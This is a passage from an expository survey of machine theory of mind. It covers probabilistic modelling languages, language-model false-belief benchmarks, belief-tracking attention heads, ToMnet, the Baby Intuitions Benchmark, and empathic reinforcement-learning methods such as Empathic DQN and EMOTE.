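Each of the models so far describes one situation. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind is what lets someone build all such models, and that no single model is the theory, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. They propose that the theory has the form of a small programming language, such as memo, which cognitive scientists already use to write models of this kind. Its vocabulary includes "chooses", "thinks", "observes", "knows" and "wants".

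In memo, the line `Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=exp(quality(b) - distance(b)))` makes Ali more likely to pick a bar if it is good and close to where he works. (`wpp` means "with probability proportional to".) To model someone else's view of Ali, a programmer puts this line inside that person's `thinks` block. These blocks can be nested, so Zoe can have beliefs about what Ali thinks she will do.

Suppose there are two bars. Quality minus distance is 2 for the tavern and 1 for the club, so Ali goes to the tavern with probability 0.73. Meeting him is worth 10 to Zoe, but she does not know where he will go. Her expected reward is 7.3 at the tavern and 2.7 at the club, so she almost always picks the tavern, and they meet about 73% of the time.

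In a general-purpose language for probabilistic models, it is easy to accidentally give an agent knowledge it shouldn't have. Suppose the programmer rewards Zoe for being where Ali is, but forgets that she has to average over the places he might be. The program still runs, and it puts their chance of meeting above 99.99% because the model gives Zoe knowledge of Ali's actual location. A child who fails the Sally-Anne test makes a similar mistake. Memo keeps Ali's real choice separate from Zoe's beliefs about it, and the faulty version won't run.

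Chandra and colleagues conclude that memo's theory of mind consists of the restrictions it imposes. Different restrictions would give different theories, such as that of a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. The evidence that people think this way comes mainly from worked examples. Older frameworks for several interacting agents also assume that nobody can read minds, and Chandra and colleagues regard those frameworks as special cases of their proposal.

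For engineers, memo saves work and catches a serious kind of mistake before a program runs. But someone still has to list the bars and decide what Ali likes about them, and memo will accept a coherent program even if its model of Ali is quite wrong.

### Asking a language model directly

The simplest approach is to leave out the planner, give a language model the story and ask what the person believes. Early results from this approach shaped the debate. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks that removed the false belief. In one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still failed to recognise that the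 person would know what was in it.

Older models were also much worse at inferring beliefs from actions than from perceptions. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) list scores on pairs of stories in which a character either notices a change or misses it. GPT-4 identified the character's belief correctly in both versions 97% of the time when the story described what the character had seen, but only 40% of the time when it had to infer the belief from what the character did.

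Newer tests are designed to rule out the shortcuts that Ullman exposed. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The story mentions two colours and the order of the painters is random, so a model can't reliably answer by copying the only colour mentioned or repeating the last one. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed to solve this reliably, while three with about 7 billion solved it whatever the order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Steele and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of 41 open models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters know.

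Longer stories are still harder for the models that researchers have tested. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. In their system, PDDL-MIND, a language model translates a story into a starting state and a list of actions. An ordinary program then carries out the actions, skips any that are impossible, and records where everything is and who has seen or heard what. The language model uses this record to answer questions about the story.

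The table compares several approaches on three benchmarks. MuMa-ToM involves several people who act and talk, and FanToM uses conversations in which people know different things. Scores are percentages.

| Who or what answered | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 asked directly (a 2024 score, now history) | 48.0 | – | – |
| o3-mini asked directly | 55.6 | – | – |
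| DeepSeek-R1 asked directly | 61.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked directly | 69.4 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 75.5 | 81.4 | – |
| 405-billion-parameter planner, with video | 81.3 | – | – |
| PDDL-MIND with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 88.8 | 78.5 |
| PDDL-MIND with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 79.3 |

The human score on MMToM-QA is for people who had only the text; people who also had the video scored 93.0%. Small differences between rows mean little, because the questions were prepared differently from paper to paper. For example, AutoToM's own comparison gives GPT-4o only 44.0% on MMToM-QA, and Yi and colleagues list AutoToM at 83.0%. All the models in the table are well behind today's best, so their direct scores do not show what current models can do.

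The table does show how much a reliable record of events helps. Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can follow a story and reveal little about whether it can reason about beliefs. That conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs. Their program tracks who has seen and heard what, as Leonardo did for the people around it, and many would count that as part of theory of mind.

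Some of the remaining errors are clearly about minds. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers and found that 27 came from faulty reasoning about a correct record. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. Walking away from something is evidence of wanting something else, so GPT-4o made the food-truck inference backwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also weaker on goals in MMToM-QA. When asked directly, it answered 93.3% of the belief questions correctly, but only 51.5% of the goal questions.

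### Beliefs inside the network

A model might pass these tests without keeping a character's beliefs separate from the facts, so researchers also examine its internal activity. Zhu and colleagues gave a small open model, Mistral-7B, stories such as one about a barista who does not see a co-worker swap her oat milk for almond milk. They trained simple classifiers to read from the model's attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) whether a statement about the milk was true and whether the barista believed it.

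The researchers could read what was true from many attention heads, but they could read what the barista in the story believed, with an accuracy above 80%, only from a small group in the middle layers. When they shifted the activity of these heads towards the character's view, the model's score on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, though its score on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. This suggests that the model uses the information and does not merely contain it. *Mechanist* (2026) describes similar "belief heads" in two other families of open models. These heads form during training as the corresponding abilities appear.

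Suppose a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Steele and colleagues found that one part of the model's internal activity holds the colour and another determines whether the answer reflects Anna's belief or reality. When they copied the first part from a story with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour, whether the question was about Anna or about the cup. When they swapped the second part, the answer switched between Anna's belief and reality, but the colour still came from the original story. Leonardo kept a complete record for each person, whereas these models seem to look up what Anna believes only when a question requires it.

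The experiments cover a few sentence patterns, nearly all about colours, and do not test whether a model can predict what Anna will do. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether such internal states amount to beliefs.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models represent other people's beliefs more reliably as they grow larger, but these representations change with the wording of the prompt even when the wording should not matter. Their representations of facts are steadier. The survey also warns that models which correctly state what someone believes do not always act accordingly. For example, a robot could say that the resident will look for her glasses on the table but still put them in the drawer.

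## Neural networks trained on observed agents

An inverse-planning observer can't infer anything until its designers specify how agents plan. ToMnet, the network Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind describe in *Machine Theory of Mind*, learns this from examples. Given a new actor's behavior in a few small mazes, it predicts what the actor will do in another.

### How ToMnet models a new actor

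ToMnet has three parts, which its designers train together:

1. The character net reads the actor's past episodes. It turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to get a description of this actor.
2. The mental-state net reads the current episode so far, along with that description, and produces more numbers to represent the actor's present state of mind.
3. The prediction net combines all these numbers with the current layout of the maze. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the actor will take each object, and a map of the squares it is likely to visit, in which earlier visits count for more.

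ToMnet's input includes the whole maze and every move, but not what the actor wants or what kind of actor it is. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the action the actor took. The actor keeps changing during training, so memorising one actor's habits does not help. The network has to learn what the actors have in common and how to tell them apart after a few observations, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

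In Bayesian terms, what the network has learned about actors in general is its prior, and the description of one actor is the result of updating that prior. A simple experiment puts numbers on this. Rabinowitz and colleagues created actors that ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions (four directions or staying put) with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every actor had a strong favourite. In another, most actors spread their choices more evenly. If an actor has taken an action n times in N observations, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will take that action next as

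(n + α) / (N + 5α),

where α is 0.01 for the predictable population and 3 for the erratic one. Before any observations, the probability of a step to the left is 0.2 in both. After one step to the left, the probability of another is 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 for a predictable actor but only 4/16 = 0.25 for an erratic one.

ToMnet's predictions came close to the Bayesian values, although nobody had given it the formula. When trained on both populations, it also learned to infer which kind of actor it was observing. But a network trained on only one population made worse predictions about the other. A robot trained only on young, healthy people would likewise start with the wrong expectations of a resident who tires easily.

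### Predicting actors it had never met

The next actors had goals and moved through an 11 by 11 grid with random walls and four coloured objects. Each actor strongly preferred one object, lost a little reward with every step, and planned the best possible route. ToMnet's predictions improved as it observed more of an actor's past steps. Even with no observations they were better than chance, because some behaviour does not depend on which object the actor prefers. For example, an actor shut in with a single object will take it to avoid losing more reward by wandering.

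Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the actors a much higher penalty per step, so that these usually took the closest object. If an actor had gone a long way to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the next maze. If the actor had taken a green object close by, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something close by. So ToMnet did not treat every object an actor picked up as the one it liked best.

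In a harder experiment, the actors were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. To earn the full reward, an actor had to reach a star and then its favourite object. Some actors were blind and received only their last action and reward as input. Others could see the 5 by 5 squares around them but had no memory, and the rest had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these actors and tested on 120 new ones. The table shows its results on the new actors, with and without two of its parts. The probability is the average (geometric mean) that the model assigned to the action the actor took, and random guessing would give 20%. The last column is the average error in predicting which objects the actor would take.

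| Parts in use besides the prediction net | Probability given to the real action | Error on objects taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.36 |
| Mental-state net | 38% | 0.30 |
| Character net | 42% | 0.16 |
| Both | 48% | 0.14 |

The character net helped most with predicting the objects, since an actor's history shows its preferences. When the researchers gave the full network a different actor's description, the probability fell to 18%, so using the wrong history was worse than having none.

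ToMnet predicted new actors almost as well as the ones it had trained on, but the new actors were not very different from the old. The researchers had made four actors from each trained network by swapping the colours it saw, so each set of 120 actors came from 30 networks, and all the networks had learned the same task in the same way. The experiment shows that ToMnet can predict new individuals of a familiar kind.

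When ToMnet's designers limited how much information its character description could hold, the network grouped the actors by kind and by favourite object. It also split those with sight but no memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference the designers had not noticed. For blind actors, it left the favourite object at a default value, because their preference had no effect on where they went. An observer that learns only from movements will miss such preferences in people too, such as a love of cherry pie in someone who never passes a bakery.

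### Objects that move out of sight

To test whether ToMnet could handle false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues set up the maze so that whenever an actor reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly change places. An actor with a 5-by-5 window could detect a swap only within two squares of where it stood, while ToMnet's input covered the whole maze.

In the ToMnet version of the Sally-Anne test, an actor sees its favourite blue object, walks on to a star, and then decides whether to go back. In some runs, the objects swap places when the actor reaches the star. The swap made the actor much less likely to turn back if it could still see the square where the blue object had been, but had no effect if that square was out of view. ToMnet predicted both patterns, and also predicted that an actor that had missed a swap would correct its course later.

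ToMnet did not learn exactly where an actor's view ended. A swap outside that view did not affect the actor's next move, but ToMnet predicted a small effect that shrank with distance. Leonardo used geometry to determine where a view ended, so its designers controlled how sharp that boundary was.

Learning from behaviour has an advantage here, though. When ToMnet was trained on actors with windows of different sizes, it inferred from an actor's past episodes roughly how far that actor could see. It could easily pick out the blind actors and those with a 3-by-3 window, but could not tell 7-by-7 from 9-by-9, since those two behaved almost alike. A robot that learned this way might discover how poorly the resident sees without her glasses, which calculating sight lines would not show.

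### Where would the belief labels come from?

ToMnet had predicted only what actors would do. A considerate robot may also need to know what someone believes before she acts on it, so that it can tell her that her glasses are in the drawer before she looks elsewhere. Rabinowitz and colleagues added an output for beliefs. To get the correct answers for training it, they trained the actors to report where they thought each object was, as a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being gone. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the actors' movements alone. It correctly predicted that actors with smaller windows would report more false beliefs.

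The reports came from the same memory that guided the actor's movements, but they did not influence what it did. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not scale. It requires access to other agents' beliefs during training, and an observer cannot predict someone's beliefs about everything.

Later systems have often kept the labels. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a ToMnet-style network to predict a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, in the cooking game Overcooked. The intentions come from a fixed list, and the game supplies the correct ones for training. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses no belief labels and learns how several beliefs change together over time from only what people observed and did. This improved its predictions of how people acted in real wildfire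 evacuations. But the inferred beliefs are hard to check because there is no record of what the evacuees believed.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

ToMnet's test mazes came from the same random generator as its training mazes. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether networks like ToMnet can apply what they learned to a different kind of situation. Its tasks are based on experiments with infants, who tend to look longer at events they do not expect.

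In each task, a model watches eight short animations of a simple shape moving around a grid. The ninth animation has two versions, and the model is right if it rates the implausible one as more surprising, so guessing gives 50%. For example, a shape might go to the same object eight times, always in roughly the same place, before the two objects in the grid swap places. Infants expect the shape to go to the same object in its new place, and would be surprised if it went to the old place, where the other object now is.

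The networks first trained on 28,000 simpler episodes. Some showed a shape finding its way to a single object, and others showed it choosing between two objects right beside it. To pass the test, a network had to put these together. Gandhi and colleagues tried three networks which, like ToMnet, compress the earlier animations into a description of the actor. Two predict its actions and one predicts the next frame of the video. Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, then tried inverse planning on the same tasks. These are the scores, in per cent:

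| What the model should expect | Simple action network | Recurrent action network | Recurrent video network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An actor goes to its favourite object, wherever that is | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| A new actor may have different tastes | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| An actor takes another object if it cannot reach its favourite | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
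| An actor moves efficiently, unless it has wandered before | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| An actor fetches a key only if a barrier is in its way | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |

The two recurrent networks predicted in about 70% of trials that the actor would go to the closer object, regardless of its preference. The simple network scored well below chance because it had learned the actor's favourite place instead of its favourite object. A robot that made these mistakes would bring the resident whatever was nearest to her, or keep bringing whatever was now where her book used to be.

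Some of the better scores are also misleading. The networks were good at finding short routes, but the recurrent ones predicted efficient routes even for actors that had wandered in all eight animations, and scored only 50% to 57% on that part of the task. In the task with keys, the networks mostly predicted that the actor would go straight to the object. This was nearly always right when there was no barrier, but when a barrier blocked the object, the three networks scored between 47% and 63%.

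The Bayesian model keeps a separate estimate of each actor's preferences and efficiency, and updates both after every animation. Suppose it starts by treating every strength of preference between two objects as equally likely. If an actor then chooses the blue object eight times, the model assigns a probability of 9/10 to the actor choosing blue again. For a new actor, the probability is 1/2. If walls surround the blue object, the model removes it from the possible goals and predicts that the actor will choose the other one. The model rates the last animation as implausible if the actor's goal, efficiency or movements differ too much from those in earlier animations.

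These near-perfect scores are weaker evidence for Bayesian models than they look, because Tan and colleagues built in the assumptions that the benchmark tests, along with rules for how walls, keys and locks work. For their main results, they also gave the model the position of every object, so it did not have to interpret images. They acknowledge that more realistic surroundings and more complex goals would take more work to model. The result shows what an observer needs to know to pass these tests, but not how it could learn this on its own.

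Other neural networks have since done better. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) represented the actors and their surroundings as a graph, and improved on earlier results in three of the five tasks, by up to 48.9%. Unlike earlier networks, this one could link a preference to a particular actor. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold) tested a video transformer, which also came closer to infants' judgements than the recurrent networks had. So the original failures seem to come from those networks and their training, and do not show that a network can't learn to make these judgements from examples.

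In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave the benchmark to 11-month-old infants, who did expect actions to be directed towards objects. Infants can form such expectations after a few animations, though they also have nearly a year's experience of people. None of the tasks involves a false belief, so the benchmark does not show whether ToMnet understood the hidden swaps.

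### Understanding beliefs or matching patterns?

Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin doubt that it did. In a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, they describe their own version, ToMnet-N. It predicts one action at a time, is trained on more varied maps, and leaves out the mental-state net, which they thought might encourage the network to take shortcuts. ToMnet-N still predicted the actors' paths accurately, including in a false-belief test. But about 10% of its training data was false-belief scenarios, and Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin conclude that it mostly recognised patterns from those.

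Rabinowitz and colleagues had already trained another ToMnet on the same actors in mazes where the objects never swapped, and then tested it on swaps. Its predictions followed the same pattern as before, although no actor in its training data had acted on an outdated belief about where an object was. This is better evidence than the workshop paper offers, because Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin give no figures for their claim and do not describe a version of ToMnet-N trained without false-belief scenarios. Their network also lacks the part of ToMnet that follows the current episode, so it may have relied on patterns that ToMnet did not need.

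Still, ToMnet may have passed the test with a rule of thumb. In ordinary mazes, an observer can do well by predicting that an actor will return to where it went past its favourite object, and that only nearby things will change its course. The same rule works for hidden swaps, and it would produce the soft boundary that ToMnet learned. The rule works because these actors see a square window around themselves, so distance is a good guide to what they can see. It would fail if a screen stood between a person and a cup two metres away. A better test would train the network in open mazes and then add screens, or put the actor on a hill with a long view.

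Networks can sometimes go beyond the patterns they trained on. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small language models only on what one character believes. The models then scored well above chance on questions about what one character thinks another believes. But success on one kind of new case does not guarantee success on another, and a home robot will meet many situations that its designers did not test.

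### Scaling up without knowing what the numbers mean

Even if ToMnet represents beliefs, it does so as unlabelled numbers, so an engineer cannot easily find the ones that encode where the resident thinks her glasses are, or change them to predict what she would do if she knew about the drawer. Most of the early successors that Mao and colleagues review made the network more capable without solving this problem. ToMnet+, for example, infers an actor's social network from its past movements and uses that network to predict where the actor wants to go, with over 80% accuracy.

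Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) moved from small grids to a map of a real university campus with 3,185 locations. They simulated 100 people with different favourite destinations, each of whom made 1,000 trips by the shortest route. Their model, HiVAE, takes the first part of a trip as input and computes three sets of latent variables in turn, which they call beliefs, desires and intentions. It then uses these variables to predict the destination.

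They measured the predictions with the Brier score,

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of location i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true destination and 0 everywhere else. A perfect prediction scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong place scores 2. These are the average scores after different shares of the trip:

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse planning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
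| ToMnet | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| HiVAE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

HiVAE scores far higher than the other models, but its score hardly changes as the trip goes on. This is odd, because the first quarter of a walk usually fits many more destinations than the last stretch does. A model that infers the destination from the route should therefore improve along the way, as inverse planning does. HiVAE also has no character net and treats everyone alike, so a person's history cannot easily explain its high early score.

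HiVAE's latent variables may not represent the mental states they are named after. Training rewards the model for predicting the destination and for reconstructing its input from each set of variables, but nothing makes the "belief" variables correspond to anyone's beliefs. Doering and colleagues call this a critical limitation and suggest additional training goals, such as making the desire variables similar for trips to the same place.

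### Separate channels for beliefs and desires

In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) tried to make a neural theory of mind interpretable without losing the advantages of neural networks. The HiVAE team took up this approach later in 2026. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) describe a model in which every prediction has to pass through explicit beliefs and desires.

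Their simulated campus has 24 destinations: four each for classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and rest. Each actor has fixed tastes and a list of the places it believes are closed. All of them are really open, so each of these beliefs is false. An actor decides what kind of place it wants, chooses one that it believes is open, and walks there by a fairly short route. The model works as follows:

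1. It reads ten of the actor's past trips and estimates how much the actor likes each place.
2. It compares those trips with the actor's five most recent ones and estimates which places the actor believes are open. If someone who used to eat at a café has stopped going, she may think it has closed.
3. It predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path.

The last step makes its prediction using only the estimated beliefs and desires, without direct access to the past trips, so a researcher can change either estimate and see how the prediction changes. The simulation supplies the actors' true beliefs and desires as labels for training, but the model doesn't receive them afterwards.

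Halfway through a trip, the model named the right destination 36.3% of the time for actors it had trained on and 36.1% for new ones. Random guessing would get 4%. With the whole path, the model was right 55.6% and 56.9% of the time, respectively. The whole path includes the destination, so the model was wrong about more than four in ten actors that had already arrived. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last one. An inverse-planning model that knew how the actors choose their routes was slightly worse halfway, at 34.8%, but reached 93.1% with the whole path.

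The separate channels had no consistent effect on prediction accuracy. Doering and colleagues compared the model with a similar network that trained on the same labels but could also use the past trips directly. When the actors had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from the training data, the model with separate channels scored 51.9% on whole paths and the other network scored 43.6%. In a later set of runs on combinations that were in the training data, the model with separate channels scored 19.6% and the other network scored 25.3%.

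The model was much weaker at detecting false beliefs. It correctly judged whether an actor thought a place was open or closed 76.1% of the time. However, the actors believed that only about 13.5% of places were closed, so a program that always answered "open" would be right about 86% of the time. A fairer measure is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the false beliefs it reports that are real, and R is the share of real false beliefs that it reports. The model scored 33.3%. Always answering "open" would score 0%, but always answering "closed" would score 24%, so the model is only modestly better than a program that assumes everyone is wrong about everything.

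Doering and colleagues suspected that the model had too few false beliefs to learn from. They ran another simulation in which the actors believed that about 30% of places were closed, and the F1 score on test trips rose from 39% to 52%. But always answering "closed" would score 46% in the new simulation, so most of the rise could come from false beliefs being more common.

### What if she believed something else?

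The model keeps beliefs and desires separate so that researchers can ask "what if" questions. Doering and colleagues stopped the model halfway through a trip and replaced the actor's estimated desires with those of someone who wanted food, for example. The probability of the matching destinations rose by an average of 13 to 34 percentage points, depending on the actors and how the researchers made the change.

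Beliefs had a much smaller effect. When the researchers changed the model's estimate so that the actor believed its destination was closed, the probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar actors and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulation, an actor never chooses a place it believes is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. When the researchers averaged each actor's results to account for repeated trips, only the fall for new actors was clearly more than chance.

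They also made the same changes to the simulated actor and let it choose again. The model's top prediction matched the actor's new choice in only 6% to 22% of cases, and its top five included that choice in 33% to 47%. This is better than chance, but a robot could not rely on such predictions to tell what the resident would do if it told her where her glasses were.

Removing the belief channel changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the desire channel greatly reduced it. Doering and colleagues reply that false beliefs were rare in the simulation, and that the belief channel is meant to answer questions about beliefs, not improve predictions. This is reasonable, but it also means that training the network to predict destinations does little to reward accurate inferences about beliefs. During training, the F1 score for false beliefs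 peaked at 40.4% and then fell to 33.3% as the network became more specialized in predicting destinations.

The same problem would arise in a home. The resident nearly always knows where her things are, so a robot could predict most of her day without modelling her beliefs. It would go wrong when she is mistaken, which is often when she needs help. Sometimes the robot will have caused the mistake by tidying up. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot is ready to act on someone's behalf. Its designers would have to test it separately on cases where the person is wrong.

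Real people's beliefs are not labelled, so Doering and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence. For example, if someone changes her route only after a transport company announces a disruption, she probably did not know about it before. Gathering such evidence means tracking where people go. The team warns that a government or company could use the same kind of model to predict dissent or ill health without people's knowledge. They suggest asking whether people know they are being modelled and can seek redress if the model harms them.

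## Putting the machine in the other's place

A robot that could predict everything the resident would do would still have no reason to treat her well. One way to give it a reason is to make it judge its actions from her position as well as its own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman took this idea from the golden rule and built it into a learning algorithm called Empathic DQN (*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, 2019). As far as they knew, nobody had done this in reinforcement learning before.

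One reason to put a machine in the other's place is to prevent side effects. Designers might reward a robot for cleaning a room but forget to tell it not to vacuum the cat. Nobody can list every such harm in advance, but a robot that has learned what is bad for itself might guess that some of the same things are bad for others.

### Trading places with a cat

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns action values by trial and error. Empathic DQN uses two networks. The first learns ordinary action values, Q, from the robot's own rewards. After each step, the program constructs a version of the new situation in which the robot and the other agent have traded places, and the first network estimates how much the robot's best action there would be worth. The second network, which chooses what the robot does, learns to predict a mixture of the two interests:

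β × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s\*, a′)

r is the reward the robot just received, s′ is the new situation, s\* is the same situation with the places swapped, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The selfishness weight β runs from 0 to 1. When β is 1, the robot is an ordinary DQN, and when β is 0, it pursues only what it takes to be the other's interest.

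Both halves of the formula use the robot's own action values, so this is own-standards reversal. The formula puts the robot in the cat's position but keeps the robot's goals.

In the first test, the robot shares a small grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps operating, up to 500 steps. If the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, and a harmed cat leaves the grid.

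The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often. The cat was the only danger on the grid, so a robot that got rid of it survived longer. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat. Their reward included no penalty for harming the cat. They had learned from collisions that a robot does badly when a cat hits it, and through the swap they applied that lesson to the cat. An ordinary DQN with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also did less harm, but only because its designers had anticipated that harm.

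The second test has nine batteries, a robot and a simulated human who moves at random. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot takes eight and the human one, they get 5.2 and 1. If they take five and four, they get 4 and 3.4, which is fairer and adds up to more. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller amount divided by the total, which gives 0.32 for the first split and 0.92 for the second. Equality was highest at a selfishness weight of 0.5. Fully selfish robots hoarded batteries, while robots with a weight of 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human.

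Both tests simplified the swap considerably. The programmers wrote the code that constructs the swapped situation, and that code works even when the robot can't see the cat. They also gave the simulated human exactly the same use for batteries as the robot. The swapped situation contains only what the robot would see from the other position, not what the other remembers or expects. If the robot imagined itself in the resident's place after she came back for her glasses, it would see a bare table, but it would not represent her belief that the glasses were on it.

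### When the other has different tastes

Suppose a robot meets someone in a narrow hallway. It can push past her or go round through another room. Pushing past is worth 10 to the robot, and going round is worth 8 because it takes longer. When the robot imagines being in her place, it values being pushed past at 0 and being left in peace at 9. With a selfishness weight of β, the two options are worth

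pushing past: 10β + 0 × (1 − β) = 10β

going round: 8β + 9(1 − β) = 9 − β.

When the weight β is 0.5, pushing past is worth 5 and going round is worth 8.5, so the robot goes round. The two are equal at β = 9/11 (about 0.82), and above that the robot pushes past.

Now suppose she does not mind a nudge but is frightened when the robot disappears and comes back from behind her. By her standards, pushing past is worth 9 and going round is worth 0. At a weight of 0.5, the options should then be worth 9.5 and 4, and the robot should push past. But its calculation does not include her tastes, so it still goes round.

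Making the robot less selfish does not help. It estimates that going round is better by 3.5 when its own interests have a weight of 0.5, and by 6.25 when that weight is 0.25, so the more it considers her, the more strongly it favours the option she dislikes. A completely selfish robot would have made the right choice by pushing past, but only by luck.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the robot has a padded shell and has never been harmed by a collision. It then values being pushed past at 9, the same as being left in peace. Pushing past scores 2β higher, so the robot does it at every weight above 0, even if the person in the hallway is frail and could fall.

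Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy, and that two people can disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They suggest separating the rewards that most agents share, such as those for avoiding physical harm, from those specific to a task or agent. The robot could also learn from signals that its empathy has failed, or infer the other's rewards by inverse reinforcement learning and use the swap only as a first guess about an unfamiliar kind of agent. Another option is to count only negative rewards, in the spirit of the silver rule.

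Empathic DQN considers only one other agent, which leaves open how a robot should treat several others at once. The robot could average its estimates for everyone nearby, a roughly utilitarian approach, or focus on whoever is worst off.

### What would I want if I moved like that?

A machine can also use itself as a model to find out how someone else's goals differ from its own. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes one version, called Self Other-Modeling. Each agent has a network that takes a situation, its own goal and its guess about the other player's goal, and produces the probability of each action. To improve that guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position with the two goals swapped, and adjusts the guess until the network predicts the move the other player has just made.

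In one test, two agents move around a grid with 12 coins, four in each of three colours. Each agent has a colour and does not know the other's. Both receive the same reward at the end:

R = (coins of one agent's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)².

If the agents pick up all eight useful coins and nothing else, the reward is 16 + 16 = 32. If they pick up four coins of one agent's colour and two of each other colour, the reward is 16 + 4 − 4 = 16, so agents do better if they discover the other agent's colour early. Agents with Self Other-Modeling got higher rewards than agents that did not model their partner or that used a separate network to predict the partner's moves.

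The method assumes that both players would act alike if they had the same goal, and that the other player's goal is one the agent could have had itself. The agent uses the method only to increase its own reward. Raileanu and colleagues also tested it in a competitive game, where knowing what the other player wants helps the agent win.

In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) wanted a machine that could recognise a taste it does not share. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and hates liquorice watches another person enjoying liquorice. The watcher can understand that pleasure by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

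EMOTE puts the learning agent in another agent's place with a component called an Imagination Network. Suppose the learning agent collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones. The other agent sees a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, and goes left. The learning agent would have gone down. The Imagination Network redraws the scene with the colours swapped, so that the learning agent would go left too. EMOTE then uses the learning agent's action values for the redrawn scene to estimate the other agent's action values for the original.

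To keep the network from redrawing more than it needs to, training minimises

(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the other's action) + δ × (difference between the two scenes),

where δ is between 0 and 1. The prediction error is −log p, where p is the probability that the learning agent would take the other's action. Suppose it values moving towards its own colour at 2 and moving towards the other colour at 0. The error is then 2.13 for the original scene and 0.13 for the redrawn one. If exchanging the pellets counts as a difference of 2, the network exchanges them when δ is below 0.5 and leaves the scene alone when δ is higher. As δ approaches 1, the redrawn scene becomes the original one and the learning agent is back to imposing its own tastes.

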